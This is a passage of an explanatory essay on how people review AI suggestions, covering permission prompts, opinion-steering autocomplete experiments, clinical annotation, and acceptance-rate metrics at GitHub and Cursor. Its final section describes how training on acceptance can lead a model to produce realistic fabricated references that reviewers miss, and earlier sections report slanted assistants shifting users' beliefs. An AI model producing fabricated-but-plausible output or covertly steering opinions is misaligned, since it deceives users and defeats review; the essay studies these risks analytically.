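- The items were commands. A programmer may recognise a destructive command immediately, whereas a false sentence usually looks like a true one. In this respect, the test was easier than checking prose.

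In ordinary use, people rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This difference supports the view that people engage more with larger proposals that they see less often. But plans may also be wrong more often, and a user can reject a good plan because she prefers another approach. Most single permission requests are probably for routine commands, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

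Some users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permissions or had told the software not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). An interface that prompts too often may therefore lead some users to stop reviewing altogether.

### When reading less makes sense

Reviewers can reasonably choose not to read everything. If errors are rare enough, checking takes more time than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer checking a short brief with nine figures from company filings. Looking up each figure takes three minutes, so a full check takes 27. A wrong figure that gets through takes someone ten hours to deal with later.

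If a share *q* of briefs contains an error, then skipping the check costs an average of 600*q* minutes per brief. A full check pays when this is more than 27 minutes:

600*q* > 27, so *q* > 4.5%

At an error rate of 2%, skipping the check costs 12 minutes on average and saves 27. At 10%, it costs 60.

This calculation assumes that a full check finds every error. If it finds only a share *c* of them, the threshold rises to 4.5% divided by *c*. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students who only accepted or rejected suggestions caught 35% of errors. At that catch rate, a 27-minute check would be worthwhile only if the error rate were above about 13%. People who are bad at finding errors therefore have less reason to look for them.

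A reviewer can also check for a while and then stop. Lijo models this with a second example, in which finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600, as before. The chance of missing an error after *V* minutes of checking is e^(−*V*/5). Finding the error saves 590 minutes, so further checking stops being worthwhile once the chance that the brief still contains an error falls to 5/590, or 0.85%. Reaching that point takes about 12 minutes if 10% of briefs start with an error, and about four if 2% do. In both cases, 0.85% of briefs go out with an error.

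In this model, as the AI improves, the reviewer spends less time checking, but the number of errors that get through does not fall until the AI's own error rate drops below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile. So a reviewer who reads less as the AI improves may be behaving sensibly, even though readers of the finished text see no improvement. The exact result depends on the assumption about how quickly people find errors.

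Lijo tested some of the theory's predictions, but only with an AI reviewer whose instructions stated the costs in the first example. When told that 2% of drafts contained an error, the reviewer checked nothing in about three quarters of cases. When told 10% or more, it checked everything. When the true rate was 30% but the instructions said 3%, it made no checks in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. No briefs did when the reviewer knew the true rate. This shows how a false belief about quality could lead a reviewer to skip checks that take little effort and miss errors as a result, but it isn't evidence about how people behave.

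People rarely know the error rate, and they can't learn it from drafts they haven't checked. By Lijo's rule of thumb, a reviewer would have to check about 67 drafts carefully and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.5%. At 27 minutes per draft, that takes about 30 hours. A reviewer who skips the checks also finds fewer errors, and may take this as a sign that the model has improved.

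The reviewer who saves time by skipping a check may not be the person who loses time to the mistake. If a missed error takes up 600 minutes but only 60 of them are the reviewer's, checking saves her time overall only when the error rate is above 45%. This could explain many of the unread approvals that look like inattention. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, for example, a busy reviewer who approved a change quickly may have saved time but left more work for whoever later had to fix it.

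The calculation is very different for dangerous commands. If reading a command takes five seconds and approving a bad one destroys eight hours of work, reading saves time on average if more than one command in 5,760 is that bad and the reader would recognise it. Approving without reading may have made sense for Anthropic's testers, who had no such work to lose, but it would make much less sense for someone working on her own project.

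A rational decision to save effort doesn't fully explain the radiologists' results, though. A missed cancer in the test session would have harmed nobody, so radiologists who weighed only the consequences would have tried less hard there. Yet they found more of the cancers in that session.

### When the reviewer is also the writer

People acting out of habit tend to do whatever takes the least effort, and in a writing tool that isn't always accepting the suggestion. A permission prompt holds up the work until someone answers it, so a programmer who has stopped reading the prompts will probably approve it. A grey completion stays out of the text unless the writer accepts it, so a writer who has stopped noticing completions may miss useful suggestions more often than they let in errors.

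But a writer who does use suggestions soon makes many decisions. A 1,000-word report built from 20-word suggestions takes 50 acceptances, plus any rejections. The students in Tao and colleagues' experiment made only eight decisions each, so their attention had little time to fade, and errors were common. If rare errors and repeated decisions affect people reading prose as they affect people reading scans and permission prompts, the catch rate will be lower in daily use than in that experiment.

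A writer has to know what the last sentence said before she can write the next one, whereas a programmer can approve a command and forget about it. Writing is also more varied than looking for a T among Ls, so her mind may wander less. These differences should help her notice a sentence that contradicts her argument or repeats an earlier point.

It probably helps much less with facts. Suppose a suggestion says that a bridge reopened in 2019, when it actually reopened in 2021. The writer can go on to the traffic figures with either year. To check the year, she has to stop composing the paragraph, and finding her place again takes time too. If the lookup takes two minutes and a wrong year takes an hour to correct, checking saves time overall when the error rate is above about 3%. If recovering her train of thought takes another three minutes, the threshold rises to about 8%. She could save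 those three minutes by checking all the facts at the end, but by then the accepted sentences look like her own unless the software marks them.

Someone reviewing 80 proposed changes to a finished report doesn't have to write the next sentence, so she has less reason to understand each change before accepting it. If she must answer every item to close the list, and accepting is quickest, her situation is much closer to that of the testers who saw the dangerous command after 50 routine prompts.

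## Who decides the content when every piece was approved

Someone who reads all 80 proposed changes to a report and catches every error may still end up with a report that says something she didn't set out to say.

Approving every sentence in a letter doesn't ensure that it says what the writer wanted to say, even if she read each one, agreed with it and could have deleted it. People agree with far more sentences than will fit in a letter. Suppose she believes 12 things about a proposal, six in its favour and six against, and has room for five. There are 792 ways to choose five points from 12. Six of the resulting letters argue only for the proposal and six only against it. She would accept every sentence in any of the 792, so what her letter argues depends on which points come up for approval.

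### A letter in which nothing is false

Suppose a café owner writes to her council about a plan to replace the parking on her street with a cycle lane. On balance she supports it, because cars have hit two children there this year and cyclists buy coffee. She types, "I am writing about the proposed cycle lane. Cars have hit two children on this street since January." Then she pauses, and her email program suggests the next sentence. She accepts it, and three more after it:

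- "However, the plan would remove eleven parking spaces."
- "The works would last four months, including December."
- "Deliveries already block the pavement on most mornings."
- "I would urge the council to consider alternatives before it decides."

The first three are true, and the works in December do worry her. The last seems reasonable, because councils should consider alternatives. She signs the letter, and a clerk files it with the objections.

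None of the suggestions was flawed, so she made no mistake that a catch rate could measure. If the clerk had phoned to ask whether she supported the lane, she would have said yes. She might notice the problem before sending the letter, but only if she read the whole thing and compared it with what she had meant to argue, and by then she would have been thinking about parking for several minutes.

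If most letters to councils are complaints, a model trained on such letters may continue hers as a complaint, even if it has no policy on cycle lanes.

### What people wrote with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues tested whether real writers drift in this way. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit discussion with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

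To set up the model, the software put a hidden instruction before the participant's text. With only this instruction, the model still followed the writer when she argued strongly for the other side, so the software repeated it just before her latest sentence. Another 500 people then judged which side each sentence in the finished posts took.

People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. The supportive and critical assistants each roughly doubled the odds that a sentence argued their side. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29, which is half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ from one another).

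Few participants simply let the assistant write. Participants overall wrote 63% of their sentences themselves, wrote another 25% jointly with the assistant, and accepted only 11.5% whole. Haste explained part of the effect, which was largest (0.38) among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but people who took four to six minutes still moved by 0.20.

The accepted words could account for most of this change even if no one changed their mind. Judges found that 86% of the full sentences the assistants suggested took the intended side, as did 62% of their completions of sentences people had begun. If the text people accepted was equally slanted, and they wrote the rest as the unassisted group did, about 43% of the sentences in the supportive group would have argued that social media is good. That is close to the 44% or so that comes from doubling the odds from 28%. This is only a rough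 check, because people accepted more suggestions when they already agreed with the assistant and might have made some of the same points anyway.

### What they believed afterwards

A person can send a slanted letter without changing her opinion, as the café owner did. To test whether opinions also changed, Jakesch and colleagues later asked participants whether social media is good for society. Of those who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the supportive assistant. Beliefs shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the supportive assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

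Those figures are less than half the size of the change in the text. One survey question is a cruder measure than judgements of five or more sentences, and crude measures make effects look smaller, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that people wrote things they only half believed.

Most participants didn't notice the slant. Of those who probably agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed. Only about a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought it had inspired or changed their argument. The researchers estimated who agreed with the assistant by asking people after the task what they had thought before it, and the assistant appears to have slightly influenced those answers too.

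Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Jakesch, fixed this problem in a later study. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in all. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing, and some received suggestions from GPT-3.5, about 24 words long, that favoured such testing. In the second, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4. The opinions of people who had the assistant moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's side, while those of people without it did not.

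The shift in the first experiment was nearly half a point on a five-point scale. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list and then wrote without suggestions. Their opinions moved less, so new information can't be the whole explanation.

The effect on the roughly 30% of participants who refused every suggestion is less certain. Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci said in an interview that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions," which could also mean that the average shifted with those people counted in it. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* is similarly ambiguous. If Dolan's account is right, rejecting a suggestion keeps its words out of the text but doesn't fully protect the writer's opinion.

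In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci said this surprised the team, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

One possible reason is that a warning about misinformation gives people grounds to disbelieve a claim, but these suggestions weren't necessarily false. The café owner could learn that her email program is biased against cycle lanes, and the plan would still remove eleven parking spaces. She needs the other side of the argument, which the warning doesn't supply. The experiments didn't test this explanation, and Williams-Ceci says they weren't designed to identify the cause. People may have changed their opinions to fit what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or had the assistant's arguments freshest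 in mind.

Both teams measured opinions soon after the writing, so the effect might fade within a week or grow with daily use. The assistants were also far more one-sided than a company would normally make them. The results show that suggestions can steer both text and belief, but not how large the effect would be in an ordinary email program.

### How the suggestions get into the argument

These experiments compare finished texts and later opinions, so they don't show what writers do with a suggestion when it appears. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), nineteen people wrote about social media with a slanted assistant, then immediately watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking at each point.

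Their accounts follow a common sequence. When the writer stops to think, a suggestion appears within a second or two, and she reads it instead of finishing her own thought. One participant, a trained writer, began typing faster to keep the assistant from interrupting. Next, the writer asks whether she agrees with the suggestion, which is much easier than working out what she thinks about the topic. Several people accepted sentences just because they didn't conflict with anything. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms because they "weren't wrong." Finally, the writer makes the sentence her own by shortening it or adding an example from her life, but she usually keeps its main idea.

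That last step makes the influence hard to find later. If a writer accepts the suggestion "social media spreads misinformation" and adds three sentences about her uncle's posts on vaccines, a count of accepted words will show that she wrote most of the passage, but not that the suggestion may have given her the subject.

Rejected suggestions could also influence the text. Two participants disliked a suggestion so much that they wrote a rebuttal, which devoted part of their post to a point from the assistant.

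Bhat and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the logs of 1,291 sessions. These logs come from the earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so they aren't independent evidence. Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the supportive assistant wrote more about global connections. People were assigned to assistants at random, so this difference is good evidence that the suggestions changed what they wrote about.

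Bhat and colleagues also report that the odds of a topic appearing in a post were four times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when they counted only words that people typed themselves. These figures are weaker evidence of steering because the assistant continues whatever the writer has begun. Someone who starts a sentence about addiction will get suggestions about addiction, so the writer's choice of topic must explain some of the association. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis isn't strictly causal.

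The logs also show that people had suggestions on the screen to judge for around 110 seconds of a session that lasted about 250. About 31% of the average assisted post came from the assistant, but people finished only about 7.5% sooner. If reading suggestions replaced some of the time people would have spent thinking of their own points, we would expect the assisted posts to cover a smaller range of topics, as they did.

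The interviewees felt in control throughout. One said the assistant had not influenced them because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions." That reasoning applies only to the sentences the assistant offered, not to those it never suggested. Another recognised that their post had moved away from a neutral position but was content with that because they could always change it back.

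### What nobody suggested

What a letter leaves out is hard to measure because there is no list of the points it should have made. Such a list exists in clinical annotation, where people mark every medical term in a patient's notes and link each one to an entry in a standard vocabulary. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had 18 clinicians do this for about eight hours each. The vocabulary has more than 400,000 entries, and notes are full of abbreviations such as "MS," which can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

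In part of the study, most of the clinicians saw ten recommended entries whenever they marked a term, and could search the vocabulary if none fitted. For some of these clinicians, the researchers removed the correct entry from the list for a quarter of the harder terms. These clinicians often realised that something was missing, and searched in 73% of these cases. In the rest, they tended to choose a close match, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo", when a search would have found "echocardiogram". They marked and labelled 53% of these terms correctly, compared with 76% for clinicians in the other groups. The list affected their choices even though they knew the subject and could search for other entries.

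In the other part, the software marked many of the terms in advance, and most clinicians could accept, change or delete each annotation. They accepted over 99% of the fully correct annotations. The median clinician accepted 17% of the annotations in which the software had marked the right words but given them the wrong label.

This is the best quality-control result so far. About 15% of the software's labels were wrong, and review at those rates would reduce errors to about 3% of the accepted labels. The clinicians did much better than the students who only had to click in the experiment by Tao and colleagues, probably because the clinicians knew more about their subject and because a wrong label is easier to recognise than an invented theory.

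They did less well with things the software shouldn't have marked at all, such as "sister," which isn't a medical term, or a stretch of text running across two sentences. Clinicians who saw such annotations kept a third of them on average. What they left unmarked is more relevant to who decides the content:

| Median share of terms marked | Without advance annotations | With advance annotations |
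|---|---|---|
| Terms the software had marked and labelled correctly | 89% | over 99% |
| Terms the software had not marked | 74% | 58% |
| Compound terms among those, such as "RV thrombus" | 64% | 31% |

The software marked about 76 of every 100 terms in advance. At these rates, clinicians who saw its suggestions would mark about 14 of the other 24, while clinicians who didn't would mark about 18. Clinicians with suggestions would also miss about eight fewer of the 76, so they would still mark more terms in total. A hospital that counted only the total would see an improvement, even though its clinicians were finding fewer of the terms the software missed.

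Only three clinicians worked without advance annotations, which is very few for a comparison. The earlier round, which everyone did without them, provides stronger evidence. Between the rounds, the share of such terms that clinicians marked fell by an average of 12% among those who then got advance annotations and rose by 4% among those who didn't. Only one person with advance annotations marked a larger share than before.

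The clinicians didn't notice their loss of initiative. In the exit survey, all who had used the advance annotations said these made it easier to mark the remaining terms. One clinician, who wrote of having "made sure to double check" for unmarked terms, had gone from marking 63% of them to 37%. Clinicians who had been more accurate in the first round were no less likely to lose initiative in the second.

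Levy and colleagues point out that nothing depended on the annotations, so people might take more care with a real patient's record. The clinicians were also told to mark everything, but a letter writer has no such instruction. Nothing on the page shows the letter writer that the sentence in favour of the cycle lane is missing.

### When the label comes with a proposal

Seeing a machine's label may also change annotators' judgements, even when they look at every item. Psychologists call this anchoring, the pull of a first answer on later judgement.

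In the clinical study, reviewers tended to miss the same errors. The software had labelled a patient's "persistent" cough with an entry that means mental perseverance, and ten clinicians accepted it. The name looked right, and none of them opened the definition. Around 14 people saw the software's annotations in advance, so a random pair of them would have agreed on this wrong label nearly half the time. Agreement between two people doesn't show that a label is correct if both started from the same suggestion, though annotation projects often treat agreement as a sign of correctness.

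People who form their own judgement first can still be swayed by an AI's answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at 12 faces and decided whether they were on the whole more sad or more happy. They then saw the answer from an AI system they knew had been trained for the task, and could change their own. They did so in 32.7% of the trials where the system disagreed with them and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. Switching can be sensible if the other judge is better, but this system was biased, and the researchers report that working with it made people's own judgements more biased.

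Showing annotators the AI's label first might be worse, since they would have no answer of their own to defend. That experiment didn't test this, because everyone in it answered before seeing the AI's response.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images of tissue in a made-up diagnosis task with recommendations from a fictitious system that made a particular kind of error, and later did the same task alone. The researchers concluded that people carry the system's bias into the decisions they make without it. If this holds for annotators, a company can't check how much its software influences them by switching the suggestions off for a day, because they may go on making the software's mistakes.

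### Feeling like the author

If people can't tell that suggestions have changed what they wrote, their sense of authorship is a poor guide to who decided the content. Lehmann, Markert and colleagues (2022), in *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, measured both people's sense of authorship and their typing. Eighteen people wrote short texts, such as a birthday greeting, on their phones in three ways. They typed normally, typed with a list of three GPT-2 phrases they could choose from, or let GPT-2 write one word per second while they interrupted and corrected it.

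| | No AI | List of phrases | Continuous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in characters | 260 | 340 | 338 |
| Average keystrokes | 325 | 171 | 341 |
| Of these, deletions | 46 | 40 | 188 |
| Feeling of being the author (median, 1 to 5) | 5 | 4 | 3 |

With the list, people made about 131 keystrokes, not counting deletions, for a text of 340 characters, so they typed roughly two fifths of it. Yet they rated their authorship at 4 out of 5. With continuous text, they pressed twice as many keys but felt less like the author. Their sense of authorship was stronger when they drafted and picked phrases than when they repaired a text already under way, and Lehmann and colleagues explain the difference the same way.

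A person who picks one of three suggested phrases makes a real contribution, but one limited to those three options. The feeling of authorship seems to come from choosing rather than from the range of options. This may also be why people in the study by Fu and colleagues felt more agency with sentence suggestions than with whole drafts, since short suggestions give them many more chances to choose.

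People can also put their name to a text that they don't regard as theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) ran two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which GPT-3 wrote personal texts such as postcards. Participants didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of the generated text, but they tended not to declare the AI as an author either. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but imitating their style made no difference. They were more willing to say that the text belonged to the ghostwriter when they believed it was a person, and they gave similar reasons for not crediting human and AI ghostwriters.

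A friend who gets a postcard written by GPT-3 is not deceived in an important way, and both studies took place before journals began to publish rules about crediting AI. For an organisation, though, the finding means that a name at the bottom of a document is weak evidence that the person decided what is in it. Under the criteria that Draxler and colleagues describe, medical journals already require an author to have contributed substantially to the work, drafted or critically revised the text, and taken responsibility for it, as well as approving the final version.

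### Templates, editors and colleagues

People have always taken words and ideas from others. A tenant copies a complaint from an advice website, an editor rewrites a columnist's opening, a colleague suggests a point to include, and politicians read speeches that others wrote. Few people would say that the tenant has lost control of her complaint, so it may seem unfair to say that someone who accepts suggestions from software has lost control of their text.

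This reply is right that a text can differ from what the writer would have produced alone and still be hers. Some people interviewed by Bhat and colleagues were glad to be reminded of misinformation or hate speech, which they hadn't thought of. A writer who adopts a good argument she has just learned has changed her mind in the ordinary way. A fairer test is whether she would still stand behind the letter after seeing the other points it could have included. The café owner wouldn't, while the interviewee who had drifted from neutrality and didn't mind might, but hadn't seen a version written with an assistant that leaned the other way.

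The comparison with human help is weaker in other ways. The tenant knows that the website favors tenants, and anyone advised by a colleague who drives to work can allow for that, but most users of the slanted assistants thought the suggestions were balanced. A writer has usually decided what to argue before an editor sees the draft, whereas an inline suggestion arrives while she is still deciding. A template also arrives early, but she can see all of it before she starts. An editor can also explain a change if the writer asks.

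Human advisers differ from one another, too. Suppose 1,000 residents write about the cycle lane, evenly split, and advice reverses the position taken in 100 of their letters. If the advice comes from many colleagues with different opinions, about 50 letters will change in each direction and the count will stay near 500 to 500. If it all comes from one assistant with one slant, the count becomes 600 to 400. The assistant has influenced each of those 100 people no more than a colleague might over lunch, but the council gets the wrong idea of what residents think. Mor Naaman, who worked on the opinion experiments, told Science News that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election.

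These experiments leave open how much this matters in practice. None of them gave a group the same slanted suggestions from a human co-writer, so it isn't known whether software steers people more than a persuasive colleague would. The researchers also made their assistants argue one side on purpose, so the slant of ordinary products could be much smaller or vary by topic. A small slant shared by many people can still shift the overall balance of what they write, but its effect would have to be measured.

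Naaman says he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so he at least knows where the idea came from. The café owner would have needed to write only one line first. If she had begun with "I support the cycle lane," she could still have accepted the sentences about parking and December, but the request to consider alternatives would have contradicted her first sentence.

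## Whether an acceptance rate measures quality, and what happens when models are trained on it

The café owner's email program could count each of those four sentences as a success, because she accepted every one and sent the letter without changing a word. Companies can collect huge numbers of such records because users produce them just by working. Developers use the records to judge a product, to decide when to show suggestions, and sometimes to train the model that writes them.

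### What developers do with the clicks

GitHub offers organisations a dashboard for Copilot that includes a "code completion acceptance rate," the percentage of suggestions that users accept. Acceptance also helps decide which models reach users. For next edit suggestions, the Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next change, GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month and tries the best ones on a small share of real requests. It then compares each candidate with the current model:

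| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | about the same |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4.5% |

GitHub published the first two columns of figures. The last column is their product, assuming that both are relative changes. In May and November the acceptance rate rose by about a quarter, but people accepted no more suggestions than before. They saw fewer suggestions they didn't want, an improvement users had asked for. But a company can raise its acceptance rate this way without making any suggestion better.

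Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when showing nothing is the better choice. A suggestion takes time to read, and it saves time only if the programmer accepts it. Under their assumptions, it is worth showing only if the chance of acceptance is at least

(time to read it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code herself − time to edit an accepted suggestion)

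If reading takes 3 seconds, writing takes 20, editing takes 5 and there is no wait, the threshold is 3/15, or 20%. Using records from 535 programmers, the researchers estimated that Copilot could hide a quarter of its suggestions, and that programmers would have rejected 95% of those. But the calculation counts only time spent coding. A programmer spends no time editing a mistake she hasn't noticed, so a wrong suggestion can look as valuable as a correct one.

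Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, also trains on the clicks. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how it does this for Tab, its completion feature. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *x*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

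0.75*x* − 0.25(1 − *x*) = *x* − 0.25

so the model earns most by making a suggestion only when *x* is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of jumps to other parts of the code. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs only about two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training. The model it trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, which works out at about 1% more accepted suggestions.

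Neither the threshold nor the simplified reward depends on whether the code works. Correctness matters only if it affects what people accept.

### Two reviewers with the same rate

The acceptance rate, *a*, is the sum of the two kinds of accepted suggestion, flawed and sound:

*a* = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

where *p* is the share of suggestions that are flawed, *c* the catch rate and *r* the false rejection rate. Suppose 5% of suggestions are flawed. One reviewer reads carefully, catches 80% of the flawed ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the sound ones. Another rejects 6% of everything at random. Out of 1,000 suggestions:

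| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 941 | 940 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 10 | 47 |
| Flawed share of accepted text | 1.1% | 5% |

A manager who looked only at the acceptance rates would think the two were doing the same job. Rearranging the formula shows why:

*a* = 1 − *r* − *p*(*c* − *r*)

The reviewer's ability to tell flawed suggestions from sound ones, *c* − *r*, is multiplied by *p* in the acceptance rate, so the rate shows less about that ability as the model improves and *p* falls. When 5% of suggestions are flawed, a reviewer who goes from catching none of them to catching all of them lowers the rate by only five percentage points. A reviewer who became slightly fussier about wording could lower it by the same amount.

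Better reviewers can even have a higher acceptance rate. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, half of the suggestions were flawed. Students who had to give reasons accepted 63.5% of all suggestions, and those who only clicked accepted 73%. The students who gave reasons accepted fewer of the flawed suggestions but more of the sound ones. If only 5% had been flawed and each group had accepted sound and flawed suggestions at the same rates as before, those giving reasons would have accepted about 84% of the total and the others about 80%.

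A change in the acceptance rate over time is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the careful reviewer's rate rises from 94% to 97%, which is also the share of permission requests that Claude Code users approve. The model may have improved, so that 1.3% of its suggestions are flawed instead of 5%. In that case, about 0.3% of the text she accepts is flawed. Or the model may be no better, and she may be catching only 20% of the flawed suggestions instead of 80%, which would leave flaws in about 4% of the accepted text.

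To tell these apart, a company needs to know which suggestions were flawed. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), a study of code completion, included incorrect suggestions as attention checks, and participants who accepted one failed the check. On average, participants accepted 18.4 suggestions and ignored 36.3. The study classed only 1.3 of the 18.4 as slow acceptances. The number accepted varied widely (standard deviation 30.9), so a few people who accepted a great many suggestions probably raised the average. A team's overall acceptance rate can likewise mostly reflect the habits of its heaviest users.

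### What happens to code after someone accepts it

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) matched survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users with records of their work. Copilot then ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3. Of all the measures the researchers tried, the acceptance rate correlated most closely with how productive people felt. But the correlation was only 0.24, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in felt productivity. People who feel more productive also may not finish sooner. The researchers cite a smaller experiment in which developers liked Copilot, but it made no measurable difference to how long tasks took.

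The same records show what became of the average user's accepted completions:

| Time since acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

"Mostly unchanged" means edits amounted to less than a third of the text. People had changed over a third of the completions within half a minute of accepting them, so accepting a completion was often the start of the review. By ten minutes, they had deleted or heavily rewritten about a quarter.

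Whether accepted code stayed unchanged for ten minutes did not correlate with how productive users felt. This surprised Ziegler and colleagues, who suggested that a rough template can help more than a perfect line that saves a few keystrokes. A rejected completion can also help, for example by reminding a programmer which function she wanted even if it gets the details wrong (*A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, 2024).

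Acceptance also depends on the programmer and what she is doing. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that suggestions tended to be accepted more often by developers, and in projects, with higher past acceptance rates. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers label what they were doing at each moment, such as thinking about their code or checking a suggestion. Software that predicted acceptance from the code and the usage records was right 62% of the time, and 84% when it also had those labels. A programmer's decision about the same line of code may therefore depend on whether she is waiting for help or in the middle of a thought when it appears.

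GitHub has since moved away from maximising acceptance alone. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the original Copilot aimed for the highest acceptance rate, and that the company later realised this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues had given a similar warning. Suppose users accept 27 of every 100 completions, and the company then splits each completion in half, showing the second half only to people who accept the first. If the same users accept both halves, the company will have shown 127 suggestions and recorded 54 acceptances. The acceptance rate rises from 27% to 43%, even though users have accepted the same code.

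GitHub now also counts "accepted and retained characters," the amount of suggested text that stays in the code. Splitting a suggestion doesn't increase this count. A newer model raised the count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Before releasing a model, GitHub has it complete code that comes with tests, then checks whether the result builds and passes them.

Retention can reflect errors that the user catches after accepting a suggestion, such as when she runs the program. But, like the revert rate, it misses errors that nobody notices. If a completion sets a sales tax at 7% when the legal rate is 8%, and nobody checks, the line could stay in the program for years and count as a success.

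Acceptance and retention figures also can't show how often people accept insecure code. A completion might build a database query by pasting in whatever a visitor types, which lets an attacker type in commands. The program works with ordinary input, so the programmer has no reason to go back and change the line. Measuring how often people accept such code requires planted flaws or a separate security check.

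### When developers review an AI reviewer

AI tools now also comment on code changes. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, in 239 public projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments they answered, accepted 36.4%, and passed 7.3% to colleagues for discussion. The accepted share grew by about half a percentage point a month.

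Those percentages cover only the 31,073 of 332,693 comments that got a reply. If developers ignored all the rest, they accepted about 3% of all comments. If they fixed the code without replying each time, they accepted about 94%. Neither extreme is likely, but the acceptance rate depends heavily on what developers did about the comments that got no reply.

A rejection didn't always mean that the comment was wrong. The researchers classified the reasons, using GPT-5.1 for most of the labels after checking it against their own:

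| Reason for rejecting a comment | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem didn't exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen a simpler solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% |
| The suggestion was outside the scope of the change | 10.0% |
| Somebody had already dealt with it | 4.7% |

In 42% of the rejections, the suggestion was technically valid but didn't fit the developer's plans or taste. In one case, CodeRabbit proposed code for handling errors and the developer replied that the project was still a prototype. Using the 56.3% as an error rate would therefore overstate how often the tool was wrong about the code. The study also had no independent check of the accepted comments, some of which may have led developers to "fix" code that was fine.

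Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, avoided the problem of missing replies by looking at the code itself. They counted a suggestion as adopted if a later change implemented it and that change was still in the code at merge. Across 300 public projects, developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. Adopted AI suggestions were also associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted human suggestions.

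The gap between acceptance rates for colleagues' and bots' suggestions probably reflects quality to some extent, but developers also have other reasons to follow a colleague's suggestion. They may need her approval before they can merge, and they have to keep working with her. They can ignore a bot without straining a working relationship. Comparing the 17% acceptance rate for review comments with the 97% rate for permission prompts also doesn't show which tool is better, because only the prompts hold up work until someone responds.

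### How training on acceptance can reward text that looks right

When a company only measures acceptance, a misleading number leads to a bad decision about a product. When it trains on acceptance, the model changes to fit the number. Suppose a writer's sentence needs a source and the model has no suitable one. The possible outputs might do as follows under Cursor's simplified reward, with invented acceptance rates:

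| What the model suggests | Chance of acceptance | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up reference with an odd journal name | 20% | −0.05 |
| Nothing | none | 0 |
| A note that it found no source | 30% | +0.05 |
| A made-up reference that looks real | 60% | +0.35 |

During training, the model suggests some false references that look realistic and others with odd names. Writers accept the realistic ones most often, so those get the most reward, and training makes similar suggestions more common. In the next round, writers see fewer of the odd names they could catch, so their catch rate falls even if they read just as carefully as before. This can happen without anyone asking the model to deceive, and without the model aiming to, because the reward depends on writers accepting a suggestion, and they accept what looks right.

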